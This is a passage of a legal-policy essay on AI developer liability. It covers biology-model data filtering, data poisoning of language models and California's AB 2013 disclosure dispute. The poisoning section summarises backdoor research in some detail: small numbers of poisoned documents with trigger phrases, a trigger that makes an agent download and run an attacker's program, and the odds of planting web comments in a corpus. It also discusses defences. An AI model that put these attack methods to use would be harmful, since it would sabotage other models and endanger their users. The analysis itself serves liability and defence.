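The loss differed greatly between viruses. Most of it was in retroviruses, the family that includes HIV and the one the unfiltered models had predicted best. Mutation scores for the influenza family hardly changed. A developer who published only the average loss might therefore give a false impression of how much the filter protects people against a flu pandemic.

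Fine-tuning on the removed families restored almost all of the lost performance at every model size. The most expensive case required only $47 to $79 of computing. The cost rose with model size, so an exclusion might hold better in a much larger model, but the researchers trained each model only once and tested a single design. They also measured how well the models predict, which is not a direct measure of the ability to cause harm.

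Viral protein sequences are also easier to obtain than the documents an attacker would need to undo a text filter, because most of the relevant ones are already in public databases. Excluding them from the training data therefore offers little protection against someone who can download them.

### A customary precaution that others can undo

A developer who leaves viruses out of its training data can fairly say that it followed custom. The UK AISI's summary of the protein experiments, *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), says that developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify releasing weights openly. Whether the custom is good enough depends on what the filtering prevents.

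Excluding dangerous pathogens from a biology model's training data makes it less likely that a biologist will generate part of a human virus by accident, and it may stop an attacker who cannot fine-tune a model. It does little to stop a skilled attacker, who can undo the exclusion by fine-tuning, and such attackers probably account for much of the danger.

Under the marginal reading of Hand's formula, a weak safeguard strengthens the case for adding another. Suppose, with invented figures, that deliberate misuse of a model has an expected cost of $1 million. If excluding pathogen data removes 90 per cent of that cost, further precautions can save at most $100,000 in total, but if it removes only 10 per cent, they can save up to $900,000. A developer who has warned that fine-tuning may defeat the exclusion can hardly claim a 90 per cent reduction without testing it.

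Testing is the cheapest addition, because the computing costs little, as the protein experiments showed, and Wei and colleagues have published their code. Skilled staff would cost more, but still little compared with training a large model. Developers have to test before release because they cannot recall weights that others have downloaded. *The time window before biological AI spreads*, a commentary on the period when a developer still holds a model back, says that evaluations should account for what the model could gain from additional biological data. A developer that skips such a test today has a weaker excuse than Arc had when it first released Evo 2 in February 2025, before BioRiskEval existed.

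A test only helps if the developer acts on the result. If the model is still poor at predicting or designing human viruses after fine-tuning, releasing it may be reasonable, and the developer has a record to show a court. This is currently a better defence for Evo 2 than having excluded the data. If fine-tuning makes the model good at either task, the developer should restrict access, for instance by keeping the model on its own servers or giving the weights only to vetted researchers. Chan and colleagues consider access control the most important safeguard because monitoring users and revoking their access both depend on it.

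A plaintiff who argues that the developer should not have released the weights would get no help from industry custom. Chan and colleagues cite a survey in which 61.5 per cent of the biological AI tools rated potentially dangerous were fully open-source. Rosetta Commons (2025), a community of protein-design researchers, told an American government agency that it expected no consensus among researchers on the most effective safeguard. A court could still require more than custom does, as in *The T.J. Hooper*, but it would need to identify a particular precaution whose benefits clearly outweighed its burden.

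Withholding a model's weights can hinder useful research. Arc counts more than 100,000 downloads of its Evo 2 models from one website in about a year, and researchers have used them to study the genetics of Alzheimer's disease and of farm animals. Losing such uses should count as part of the burden of withholding the weights, as it would under the risk-utility test for a product. The uses probably outweigh the danger of releasing a model that remains weak after fine-tuning. If a model is much more capable, a court could reasonably expect the developer to let outside scientists use it without giving them the weights.

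The developer would also argue that the attacker supplied the missing knowledge, but that argument is weaker for biology models than for text models. In the protein experiments, fine-tuning restored the lost ability with less than half a per cent as much data as pretraining used. The attacker would contribute the viral sequences, but the developer would have done most of the training. Causation would still be hard to prove, because somebody would also have had to obtain the DNA and grow the virus, and Chan and colleagues report that laboratory skill remains a substantial barrier.

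### The cost to vaccine and diagnostic research

Nearly all of the burden of leaving viruses out of the training data falls on virologists. Other scientists seem to lose almost nothing. In the protein experiments, filtering barely changed predictions for non-viral proteins, and results on one test of protein structure even improved slightly.

Their losses could be serious in a pandemic. *Pathogen genomic surveillance and the AI revolution* describes researchers combining ESM-2 with data on the spread of SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, to predict which changes to its spike protein would help the virus. *From single-sequences to evolutionary trajectories*, a study of the virus's evolution, notes that ESM-2's training data contained a version of that protein. Vaccine designers need to know which mutations will escape immunity, and laboratories that make diagnostic tests need to know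 which parts of a virus are likely to change, but an attacker might want the same predictions.

A vaccine laboratory can currently restore the missing ability by fine-tuning as easily as an attacker can, so the exclusion imposes little burden but also provides little benefit. A safeguard that resisted fine-tuning would burden legitimate researchers more. EBRC's *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (2025), a white paper from a consortium of engineering biologists, calls for precautions proportionate to the risk, partly because such tools matter for vaccines.

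A developer can reduce the burden by excluding less data. In the protein models with 650 million parameters, the broadest filter removed 42 times as many database entries as the narrowest but impaired predictions about viruses only 1.6 times as much. The narrowest filter, which removed only viruses that infect humans, therefore achieved over half of the effect while keeping data on plant and animal diseases. The extra benefit of a broad filter grew with model size, however, so the developer of a larger model might have reason to accept the extra loss of data.

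### Controlling new data at its source

If attackers can get around exclusions by downloading the missing data, governments could restrict access to that data instead. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels, which classify data by what an AI model could learn from it.

| Level | What a model could learn | Proposed access |
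|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data | Open |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with a log of users |
| BDL-2 | How viruses capable of causing animal pandemics cross between species or evade detection | Users with an accredited identity |
| BDL-3 | What makes human viruses transmissible, virulent or resistant to immunity and treatment | Approval of the intended use, in a secure computing environment |
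| BDL-4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses worse than known natural strains | Advance screening, in a secure computing environment |

In a secure environment, scientists send their code to the data and take away only checked results. They could train a model there, but could not export its weights if it was trained on the most hazardous data. The rules would cover only newly created data, from both private and government-funded laboratories. Congress would set up an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules, with deadlines for decisions and a right of appeal. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), a version of the proposal published in *Science*, stresses that governments should preserve open access in almost all other fields.

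Such rules would make a developer's duty clearer. Jassi Pannu, who co-wrote the proposal, told Axios in *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) that there is no expert-backed guidance on which data is dangerous, so some developers "make their best guess". If Congress made the levels binding, a developer who trained an open model on BDL-4 data would have broken a safety statute. Anyone injured by a resulting pathogen would be among the people the statute was meant to protect, so negligence per se could apply. A court might also treat the board's classification as evidence that similar older data is dangerous, even though the rules would not restrict that data.

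The rules could also reduce what a developer has to do after training. The protein experiments suggest that a model needs data from a viral family to predict that family well, since leaving out some families had little effect on the rest. If an attacker cannot get the missing data, the exclusion becomes much harder to undo. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that this would lessen concerns about releasing models openly. Part of the responsibility would then pass from the developer to the laboratories and databases that hold the data.

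### Objections to the data levels

The most obvious weakness is that existing data would stay public, including the millions of viral sequences that Wei and colleagues used. Their experiments suggest that restricting the genome of a newly discovered species would achieve little if the genomes of its close relatives were already online. The upper levels mainly cover laboratory measurements of what viruses do, which may be harder to infer. But Bloomfield and colleagues concede that some models predict viral fitness from sequences alone, and that the levels would need revision if this works generally. In the protein experiments, further training recovered part of the lost ability, even with permitted, non-viral measurements.

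Delay is another concern. Committees at the National Institutes of Health, which control access to human genetic data, can take months to decide on a request, and scientists have complained that some decisions seem arbitrary. The proposed deadlines and appeals are a response to these problems. Bloomfield and colleagues would also lift restrictions on any pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak. But makers of tests and vaccines would want the data in the first weeks of an outbreak, when nobody may know whether it will become significant. If a board has to meet before granting the exception, the data could come too late.

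Secure environments with enough chips to train large models would be expensive, so the proposal asks Congress to pay for a shared one that small laboratories could use. The rules would also need to cover every country with significant biological research, because data published in one is available in all of them. Until they did, an American developer would still have to test its model against attackers who might have the restricted data.

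## Screening for poisoned documents

A developer that leaves virology papers in a corpus knows roughly what they contain, but it knows much less about documents that somebody has planted there. In data poisoning, an attacker puts material where developers are likely to collect it, hoping that a model trained on it will misbehave. The result is often a backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase. Otherwise the model seems normal, so the people it might injure have no warning.

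### The 250-document experiments

Researchers used to describe poisoning as a percentage of the corpus. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether that percentage matters. The team included staff of the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on corpora of 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, using more text for the larger models.

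The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each corpus. The documents created a harmless backdoor that made the model write gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. The researchers chose gibberish because they could measure the effect right after pretraining, before a model has learned to follow instructions. They used perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. A rise of more than 50 after the trigger meant the text was visibly damaged.

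With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the backdoor did not take hold. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the tokens in the smallest model's standard corpus and 0.00016 per cent in the largest model's. They worked about equally well in both models, even though the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in two smaller experiments. In one, they continued training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German at a trigger. In the other, they fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 to comply, at a trigger, with harmful requests it otherwise refused. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. The second backdoor is much more dangerous than one that produces gibberish, but an attacker would have to get into the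 fine-tuning data, which developers usually collect privately. A fine-tuning dataset is also small enough for people to read much of it, so a duty to inspect is easier to justify there.

The experiments leave three large gaps. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, and commercial models can be far bigger. The team did not test whether its pretraining backdoors would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. It also warned that more complicated behaviour might require more poisoned documents.

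A later experiment by Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, suggests that it does. Their backdoor made agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer, issue a command to download and run an attacker's program. They poisoned 0.1 per cent of a 100-billion-token corpus, or about 500,000 documents, and then trained the resulting models into agents on clean data. When the trigger was ordinary-looking text, their largest model, with 4 billion parameters, issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 per cent of the test requests. With a rarer trigger, the figure was 10.5 per cent. A single training run with the rarer trigger and only 2,500 poisoned documents gave 1.4 per cent.

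So the figure of 250 documents does not hold for every attack, since ten times as many produced only a weak version of the more dangerous behaviour. But an agent may encounter the trigger many times, and one success could be enough to do serious damage.

### Why the number matters more than the percentage

If n poisoned documents contain t tokens each, their share s of a corpus of N tokens is

s = nt / N

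If an attacker had to poison a fixed share of a corpus, such as the 0.1 per cent that one earlier team assumed, the attack would require about 155,000 documents of average length in the largest corpus that Souly and colleagues used. It would require about 14 million in a corpus of 23.8 trillion tokens, the size Reflection used for Beam. In that case, a developer could argue that the size of its corpus made poisoning unlikely.

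If an attacker needs a fixed number of poisoned documents rather than a fixed share of the corpus, adding more clean documents doesn't weaken the attack. The probability of harm, P in Hand's formula, would rise as the corpus grows, because the developer has to collect from more places, any of which the attacker might reach. More people could also carry out the attack, since one person can write 250 documents.

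The date of training therefore matters in court. A developer who finished a corpus before October 2025 can argue that research at the time made small-scale poisoning look impractical for large models, but a developer who finishes one now cannot. By December 2026, the trade press was telling ordinary businesses that fewer than 300 files could mislead a language model (Anand, 2026, *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning*).

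Writing the documents does not put them in a corpus, however. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance that a planted public comment would get there. They worked on saved copies of web pages, so they never posted anything on a real site. Of 181,857 pages, 3.4 per cent had comments. When the researchers converted those pages to plain text, 71.9 per cent of the planted comments survived, and 5.5 per cent of the resulting documents then passed a standard set of filters. The chance for a page picked at random is the product:

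0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

That is about one page in 750. Graf and colleagues conclude that an attacker would have to try between 100,000 and a million pages to get 250 poisoned ones into a corpus, and they consider this feasible with automated commenting. The estimate probably makes the attack look easier than it is, because the documents in the 250-document experiments averaged 1,680 tokens and were mostly gibberish, whereas the comments averaged under 40 words on an otherwise normal page. Even so, a developer who trains on open web pages could hardly call poisoning unforeseeable after reading the estimate.

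### Earlier warnings and real attempts

Well before 2025, researchers had shown that outsiders could tamper with public datasets. When the owner of a web domain stops paying for it, a stranger can buy it and change the pictures that an image dataset links to there. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M or of COYO-700M, a similar dataset. In a private simulation, they replaced 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025 per cent of LAION-400M, and made a model misclassify a chosen image 60 per cent of the time.

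They also looked at Wikipedia, where volunteers soon remove most vandalism from the live site. But developers train on periodic copies, which include any vandalism present when the copy is made. The researchers estimated that an attacker who timed edits well could have affected 6.5 per cent of the English articles in a copy. They then searched two image datasets for signs that anyone had already bought lapsed web addresses to poison the data, and found none.

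Attackers have poisoned other kinds of AI system. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) lists three cases. Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's Tay chatbot in less than a day in 2016. At about the same time, spammers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter. Somebody also submitted altered samples of ransomware to VirusTotal, a service that identifies malicious files, and caused it to misclassify that type of ransomware. All three systems kept learning from what the public sent them, so an attacker could act after seeing how they behaved. Someone who poisons a pretraining corpus has to act months before they can see how the model behaves.

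People are now openly trying to poison AI training data. In January 2026, a campaign called Poison Fountain began asking website owners to hide links to sabotaged computer code where AI companies' crawlers would find them, according to Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*. Landymore reports no damage to any model. A Reddit group devoted to poisoning has 46,000 followers, and AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes how such groups once got a false claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies into DuckDuckGo's AI search summary. A search summary can repeat a newly found web page, so the incident doesn't show that anyone's training data was affected. These campaigns are still good evidence for a court that a developer should expect poisoning attempts.

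### Checking downloads and choosing sources

The simplest defence is to compare each downloaded file with a cryptographic hash that the dataset's publisher recorded earlier. Vassilev and colleagues recommend this as a basic check in their taxonomy of attacks and defences for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). After Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers of ten datasets, six began to include hashes of their images. The researchers also added an option to check hashes to the most popular download tool.

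The check takes few resources to run but can waste a lot of data. When Carlini and colleagues tried it on a 2018 dataset of 3.3 million pictures five years later, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A strict check would have discarded 62 per cent of the surviving pictures, most of them probably harmless pictures that websites had resized or re-saved. A developer can avoid this loss by getting a stored copy of the dataset, where copyright and privacy law allow it. Three datasets that came out after the researchers first published their warning still had no hashes. Under *The T.J. Hooper*, that slow adoption would not excuse a developer or publisher.

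A matching hash proves only that a file has not changed since the publisher recorded the hash. Checking hashes would detect a swapped picture, but not a poisoned comment that was already on the page when the crawler first visited. Carlini and colleagues point out that a general web crawl has no trusted original to compare with.

A developer could instead use only sources it trusts, but few corpora would remain usable. In Dolma 3, an open corpus for language models, Common Crawl supplies 97 per cent of the documents and Wikipedia 0.067 per cent. Giving up the open web would burden developers far more than any weapons filter. Wikipedia also has a weakness of its own.

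Graf and colleagues suggest more selective precautions. A developer could strip out readers' comments before training, or give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. It could also compare copies of the same page from successive crawls and treat newly added comments with suspicion. Since only 3.4 per cent of the sampled pages had comments, stripping them would probably remove little training data. But the researchers did not measure how much poison these steps would stop, or how much useful discussion a model would lose. A plaintiff would need an expert to provide that evidence. Most of the precautions also require a provenance record for each page.

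### Finding the planted text

Ordinary curation filters remove most web pages, but they do not detect poison. In the simulation by Graf and colleagues, 5.5 per cent of pages with planted comments passed the filters, compared with 7.2 per cent of pages with their natural comments, a difference the researchers did not consider significant. Deduplication removed none of the planted comments that passed the filters, because it compared whole documents and a short comment hardly changes the page.

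Anomaly detection looks for documents that differ from the rest. Vassilev and colleagues report that such methods work better when an attacker controls a fairly large share of the data, and they warn that finding poison in a large corpus "may be very difficult". People who read a random sample are also very unlikely to find any of 250 poisoned documents among hundreds of millions.

Gibberish poison is easier to remove than planted false claims. Developers sometimes use a language model to rewrite web pages in cleaner prose. When Graf and colleagues tested this, rewriting removed the gibberish, so it would probably stop the exact attack in the 250-document experiments. But about two-thirds of planted false claims remained. Hu and colleagues likewise found that poison in ordinary prose, which is hard for a filter to detect, worked much better than conspicuous imitations of a chat.

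An imperfect filter can still help. Suppose that 100 poisoned documents are too few to work, as in the gibberish experiments, and that an attacker gets n documents as far as the filter. The filter succeeds if it catches at least this fraction of them:

1 − 100/n

To stop an attacker who plants 300 poisoned documents, a filter must catch two-thirds of them, and to stop one who plants 2,500, it must catch 96 per cent. A filter that catches 90 per cent would therefore stop only the smaller attack. Filtering mainly helps by making attacks more laborious, and a court should count that as a reduction in P, the probability of harm, even though the filter cannot guarantee a clean corpus.

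### Testing and retraining the finished model

A developer who misses the poisoned documents and does not know the trigger would almost certainly not notice the backdoor in ordinary tests. The largest poisoned models in the agent experiments scored 58.5 per cent on general ability after pretraining, against 58.3 per cent for a clean model. Given the same test requests without the trigger, poisoned models issued the harmful command in at most 0.06 per cent of samples.

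The NIST taxonomy describes ways to inspect a model for hidden triggers. Some try to reconstruct the trigger, and others train a second model to recognise poisoned ones. Vassilev and colleagues say that researchers designed most of these defences for image classifiers with a fixed trigger pattern, and that the second approach can require training thousands of models as examples. A more basic obstacle, they say, is that nothing distinguishes a backdoor from a naturally occurring feature of the data without some assumption about the attack. They mention newer proposals to search a language model's internal workings for backdoors, or to catch triggers while the model is in use. A prudent developer might try these methods, but it would be hard to prove that one of them would have worked in a particular case.

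Evidence conflicts on how well later training on clean data removes the effects of poisoning. When Souly and colleagues kept training their language-switching model on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened. Graf and colleagues planted preferences for one brand over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault, and then fine-tuned the models on clean conversations. Their smallest model kept about 40 per cent of the effect, but the two largest, with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters, kept less than 15 per cent.

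In the agent experiments, backdoors worked more often in larger models. After three rounds of clean training, the backdoor with the ordinary-looking trigger worked on 13.1 per cent of requests in the smallest model, 51.9 per cent in the middle one and 92.7 per cent in the largest. This backdoor had barely shown until the first of those rounds taught the model to act as an agent. The type of behaviour may explain the difference. Clean conversations give a model many chances to unlearn a preference, but if the trigger never appears in them, nothing corrects the planted response to it.

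Hu and colleagues cite the 250-document study by Souly and colleagues as showing that backdoors survive later training, but Souly and colleagues say they did not assess this for their pretraining backdoors. Opposing counsel could easily challenge an expert witness who repeated the mistake.

Hu and colleagues think controlling what an agent does is more practical, because no developer can be sure its data is clean. A business can limit the agent's permissions, require a person to approve risky commands, or have software check each command before it runs. Vassilev and colleagues similarly advise treating a model as an untrusted component. Like refusals and monitoring in the weapons cases, these measures reduce the added benefit of screening the corpus. But they are often controlled by the business that uses the agent, and the developer of an open-weight model can only recommend them. Such a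 developer should at least warn its users that ordinary tests cannot rule out a backdoor.

### Manufacturing defect or negligent screening

Because the defences are weak, the legal classification matters. Suppose an AI agent in a factory encounters a trigger, runs an attacker's program and starts a machine that injures a worker. If the model counts as a product and the backdoor as a manufacturing defect, the developer is liable however carefully it screened the data. Otherwise, the worker has to prove that better screening was available and would have worked.

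Stanford Law School's *The Foundry Problem*, an essay on liability for pretraining, favours the first answer. It argues that a backdoored model departs from its intended design, and that a manufacturer who builds in a defective component is liable even if the supplier caused the defect. The essay cites no decision about a poisoned model, but its argument is good. A flaw in every copy need not be a design defect, just as a contaminated ingredient can spoil a whole batch of medicine without any change to the recipe. The developer did not want the backdoor, whereas some developers chose to train on the pornography in LAION-5B.

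The developer's best reply is that its design was to train on whatever passed its filters, and that it did so. The model would then match its specification, and any fault would lie in the choice of filters, which is part of the design. The court would have to decide whether "intended design" means the procedure for assembling the corpus or the behaviour of the finished model.

Behaviour seems the better choice, because a developer could otherwise escape strict liability by writing a vaguer recipe. But the rule would need a limit, because courts are unlikely to treat every unintended output as a manufacturing defect and hold developers strictly liable for every harmful mistake a chatbot makes. A backdoor differs from an ordinary mistake because somebody outside the company put identifiable foreign material into the product. That distinction may also answer Ramakrishnan's doubt that the manufacturing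 category fits the serious flaws of foundation models.

A fair objection to strict liability here is that it would make developers insure the public against crimes that no known precaution can reliably prevent. A hostile group could even poison a corpus to bankrupt the company that used it. The case for strict liability is that the developer chose the corpus, profits from it and can spread the cost of injuries over all its customers, while the injured worker could have done nothing to prevent the injury. Strict liability for exploding bottles rests on much the same reasoning.

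The essay also argues that developers are at fault if they use an unvetted corpus without testing it, and proposes a safe harbour for those who document their controls. Both points concern how careful the developer was, which matters in a negligence claim but not in a strict liability claim, so a cautious plaintiff would plead both claims.

A negligence claim is strongest against a developer who skipped a simple check. If the poison arrived through a swapped picture and the publisher had supplied hashes, comparing them would have caught it. The plaintiff can then point to an easy precaution, a known danger and a clear causal link. NIST's taxonomy would help to show what a careful developer knew by March 2025, although it expressly sets no legal standard and creates no defence. The claim is much weaker when the poison is in ordinary prose, because the developer can argue that every available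 filter would probably have missed it, and strict liability would change the result in those cases.

Proving that the backdoor caused the injury may be easier than proving causation in *Garcia*. An expert who knows the trigger can give the same model the same request with and without it, without having to train a second model. The agent's records of what it read before the accident may well contain the trigger. Vassilev and colleagues also describe poison forensics, which traces misbehaviour back to the training examples responsible but requires the developer to have kept its corpus.

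### The poisoner's crime

The developer's defence that a criminal caused the injury is weaker here than in most cases of misuse. Under section 449 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a third party's crime does not relieve a defendant of liability if the likelihood of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct negligent. For example, a hotel that fits no locks to its bedroom doors cannot avoid liability by blaming a burglar. Screening is meant to keep out planted text, so if the developer was careless not to screen, the poisoner's act is the danger it should have guarded against.

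The order of events also helps the plaintiff. A poisoner acts before the developer trains and distributes the model, whereas someone who uses a chatbot's advice to make a weapon acts afterward. The general rule that nobody has to stop a stranger from doing harm hardly applies to a company that delivers the stranger's work to its own customers. In product liability, tampering on a shop shelf may excuse the manufacturer because the product was sound when it left the factory, but a model trained on a poisoned corpus is already unsound when the developer releases it.

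The result changes if someone downloads a clean open-weight model, fine-tunes a backdoor into it and passes it on. The original developer's data played no part in the backdoor, so the developer has an even stronger defence than in the weapons cases, where the training data at least supplied the knowledge. The person who fine-tuned the model is responsible, along with any company that used the altered copy without checking where it came from.

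The poisoner will often be anonymous or unable to pay. American states differ on whether a jury may assign part of the blame to a criminal who is absent from the case. In states that allow this, the developer could owe only its own share, and the injured worker would bear the rest of the loss.

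## California's training data disclosure law and xAI's challenge to it

A worker injured by a poisoned model usually has to sue to learn where its training data came from. California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) requires developers to publish some of this information in advance. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2024, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 as section 3111 of the state's Civil Code. It covers generative AI systems released since January 2022 and offered to Californians, whether free or paid. Elon Musk's company xAI is asking the federal courts to block it.

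### What developers have to publish

A developer must post a "high-level summary" of its datasets on its website before releasing a system or substantially updating one, for example by retraining it. Anyone who substantially modifies a system for public use also counts as a developer, so a company that fine-tunes somebody else's open-weight model, as Character Technologies did, would have to post a summary too.

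The left column below groups the statute's twelve topics. The right column lists details the statute does not expressly require but that could matter in a negligence case.

| Topics the summary must cover | Details not expressly required |
|---|---|
| Sources or owners of the datasets; whether the developer bought or licensed them | Individual web pages, files or works |
| How the datasets serve the system's purpose | Whether safer data would have served it as well |
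| Number of data points, in general ranges; their types | How much weight each source had in training |
| Whether the data includes copyright, trademark or patent material | Which material, and whether the copies were lawful |
| Whether it includes personal information; whether it includes aggregate consumer information | Whose information, and whether children's |
| Any cleaning, processing or modification, and its purpose | What the developer removed, and how much its filters missed |
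| When the developer collected the data; when it first used it | Whether it checked the data again later |
| Whether it used synthetic data | Which model wrote the data |

The list is not exhaustive, so the state could demand more. The law exempts systems used only for security or for operating aircraft, and defence systems available only to federal bodies.

The statute contains no penalty of its own. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, expects the attorney general to enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids any unlawful business practice. State lawyers can seek fines and court orders under that law. Private plaintiffs can use it only if they have lost money or property. They can recover what the defendant took from them but not damages, so a person seeking compensation for medical bills would need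 a different claim.

### The summaries posted so far

OpenAI describes its systems together in one summary. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the summary lists public material, data from partnerships, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, and says collection began around 2018. xAI posted its summary on 30 December 2025, the day after it sued. That summary also names only broad groups, such as public internet data and third-party material, and xAI calls it a limited disclosure that reveals no trade secrets. Anthropic has also posted a summary, which Sokhansanj finds general, though less so than OpenAI's.

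Customers can learn a little from these summaries. A lawyer who reads that OpenAI trains on information from users may hesitate to enter a client's secrets. But if every company says it used public web pages and third-party material, the summaries can't help customers choose between companies.

An injured person learns even less from a training data summary. Garcia alleged that Character Technologies had trained its model on sexual conversations with children. A summary in OpenAI's style would have disclosed that the company used its customers' conversations, but not whether it excluded those of minors. Jane Doe 1, who accuses xAI of training Grok on pictures of her abuse, already knows that the company collects public internet data, but she needs to know whether it checked that data against the lists of known abuse images.

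The summaries may be more useful as evidence. A developer that has told the public it trains on users' conversations can hardly deny it in court, and an attorney general could sue over a false summary as a misleading statement. Proving that a summary is false could be difficult, though. Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful* describes a copyright suit in which Meta had identified only nine magazine issues, from a 17-year period, as training data. The judge told Meta's lawyer that the likelihood of there being only nine "seems rather fanciful to me". Meta's opponents could demand documents and the judge could order it to search again, but someone reading a summary on a company's website has no such way to check it.

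### The trade-secret claim

xAI argues that California is taking its property. xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) gives the example of two companies that build a model for lawyers. Both will probably copy the courts' own websites, but one may also think of Justia, a free legal site, or may assemble a private collection of briefs on common questions. Its model then answers questions that the other's cannot. If it has to name its sources, the rival can collect the same material at once, without the work of discovering that it was useful. Each source may be public, yet the combination is valuable because competitors don't know it, and courts have accepted such combinations as trade secrets. Judges in copyright suits also routinely forbid the parties to reveal a developer's training data, which suggests that they think it worth protecting.

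The Fifth Amendment forbids the government from taking private property for public use without compensation, and the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that this protection can cover trade secrets. Publication destroys a secret completely, so xAI describes AB 2013 as an outright taking. Alternatively, it argues that the law upsets the reasonable expectations behind its investment, because it began developing models in the spring of 2023, before the bill was introduced in January 2024. AB 2013 also does not let developers mark anything as confidential, whereas SB 53, California's law on the risks of frontier models, lets them remove trade secrets from what they publish.

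Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, knows of nobody who has won an outright-taking claim over a trade secret and doubts that xAI will be the first. He points out that a company with an ingenious way of filtering data can disclose that it filters without explaining how. He takes the complaint about older models more seriously. California can present disclosure as a condition of doing business in the state, which a developer can avoid by staying out, but a developer cannot undo the release of a model in 2023. However, the industry was so new in 2023 that a developer could hardly have counted on remaining unregulated, and California already required companies to disclose the chemicals in cleaning products and cookware.

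On 4 March 2026, federal district judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. He accepted that details of a dataset could in theory be trade secrets, but found xAI's account too abstract. According to PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, the company had conceded that "many AI companies will have overlap in the datasets they use" and had not alleged that its own were unusual in source, size or treatment. xAI could supply the missing detail by describing its sources to the judge under seal, the usual way to prove a secret without making it public.

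The claim also depends on how much detail California eventually requires. Sokhansanj notes that if the attorney general accepts summaries as general as OpenAI's, xAI will struggle to show that compliance harms it. A summary detailed enough to help an injured person would be much more likely to reveal something valuable to a competitor.

### The free-speech and vagueness claims

The First Amendment protects a right to stay silent, even about plain facts. In 1988 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made professional fundraisers tell donors what share of earlier donations had reached charity. xAI also relies on *X Corp. v. Bonta* (Smith, 2024), which reversed a lower court's refusal to block a California law requiring large social media companies to report on how they moderate content. That law required the companies to explain their policies on subjects such as hate speech and extremism.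 Definitions of those subjects are contested opinions, while the source of a dataset is closer to a plain fact.

The outcome of xAI's challenge depends largely on how strictly a court examines the law. Under strict scrutiny, the state must show a compelling interest and a rule closely fitted to it, and few laws survive. Under the intermediate test from *Central Hudson*, a 1980 case about advertising, the rule must directly advance a substantial interest and be no more extensive than necessary. Under the most lenient test, from *Zauderer* (1985), a state may require businesses to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information in commercial speech, unless the requirement is unjustified or unduly burdensome.

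xAI argues that AB 2013 fails even the intermediate test. Customers want to know how well a model works, and results from testing it would tell them more than a list of datasets. The company already publishes such results. It adds that the statute "does not compel developers to alert the public to risks or dangers", so the people most able to use the information are its competitors. This is a fair criticism, and one that somebody who wanted a much stricter safety law could also make.

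Judge Bernal applied the intermediate test, according to extracts from his order in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). He treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help people decide which model to use. A customer might want to know whether a model was trained on medical data before relying on it for medical questions. He thought it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could use the information. But he acknowledged that evidence might later show that the summaries are of limited use or that the law is broader than necessary. He concluded that xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning, which falls short of the likelihood that an injunction requires.

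xAI's vagueness claim also failed. AB 2013 does not define "dataset" or "data point", and xAI said it could not tell whether a summary should run to 100 words or 100 pages. It also pointed out that the statute refers in one place to data used to train a system and in another to data used to develop it, which could cover far more. Bernal replied that xAI used the word "dataset" without difficulty in its own complaint, and that the twelve listed topics give fair notice even if the list is open-ended. He left the difference between training and development for later.

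### The appeal

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Its best argument there may concern the burden of proof. A state that restricts or compels speech normally has to justify doing so, yet Bernal wrote that the strength of California's interest "simply remains to be seen". MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026) summarises the complaint: the judge acknowledged that consumer curiosity alone is not enough, then refused the injunction on speculation that California might someday prove more. The appeals court could accept this point and still leave states free to require disclosures for which they have better evidence.

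xAI's broader argument is that a power to demand information about products has no obvious limit. Bernal had relied on a 2025 Ninth Circuit decision upholding an Oregon law that makes drug companies explain their prices. In March, xAI's *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026) urged the Supreme Court to review that decision. By the same reasoning, the company argued, a state could make Hermès and Rolex explain their prices or Coca-Cola publish its formula. Judge Danielle Forrest raised the same concern when the Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 18 November 2026, asking California's lawyer where the power to demand information ends.

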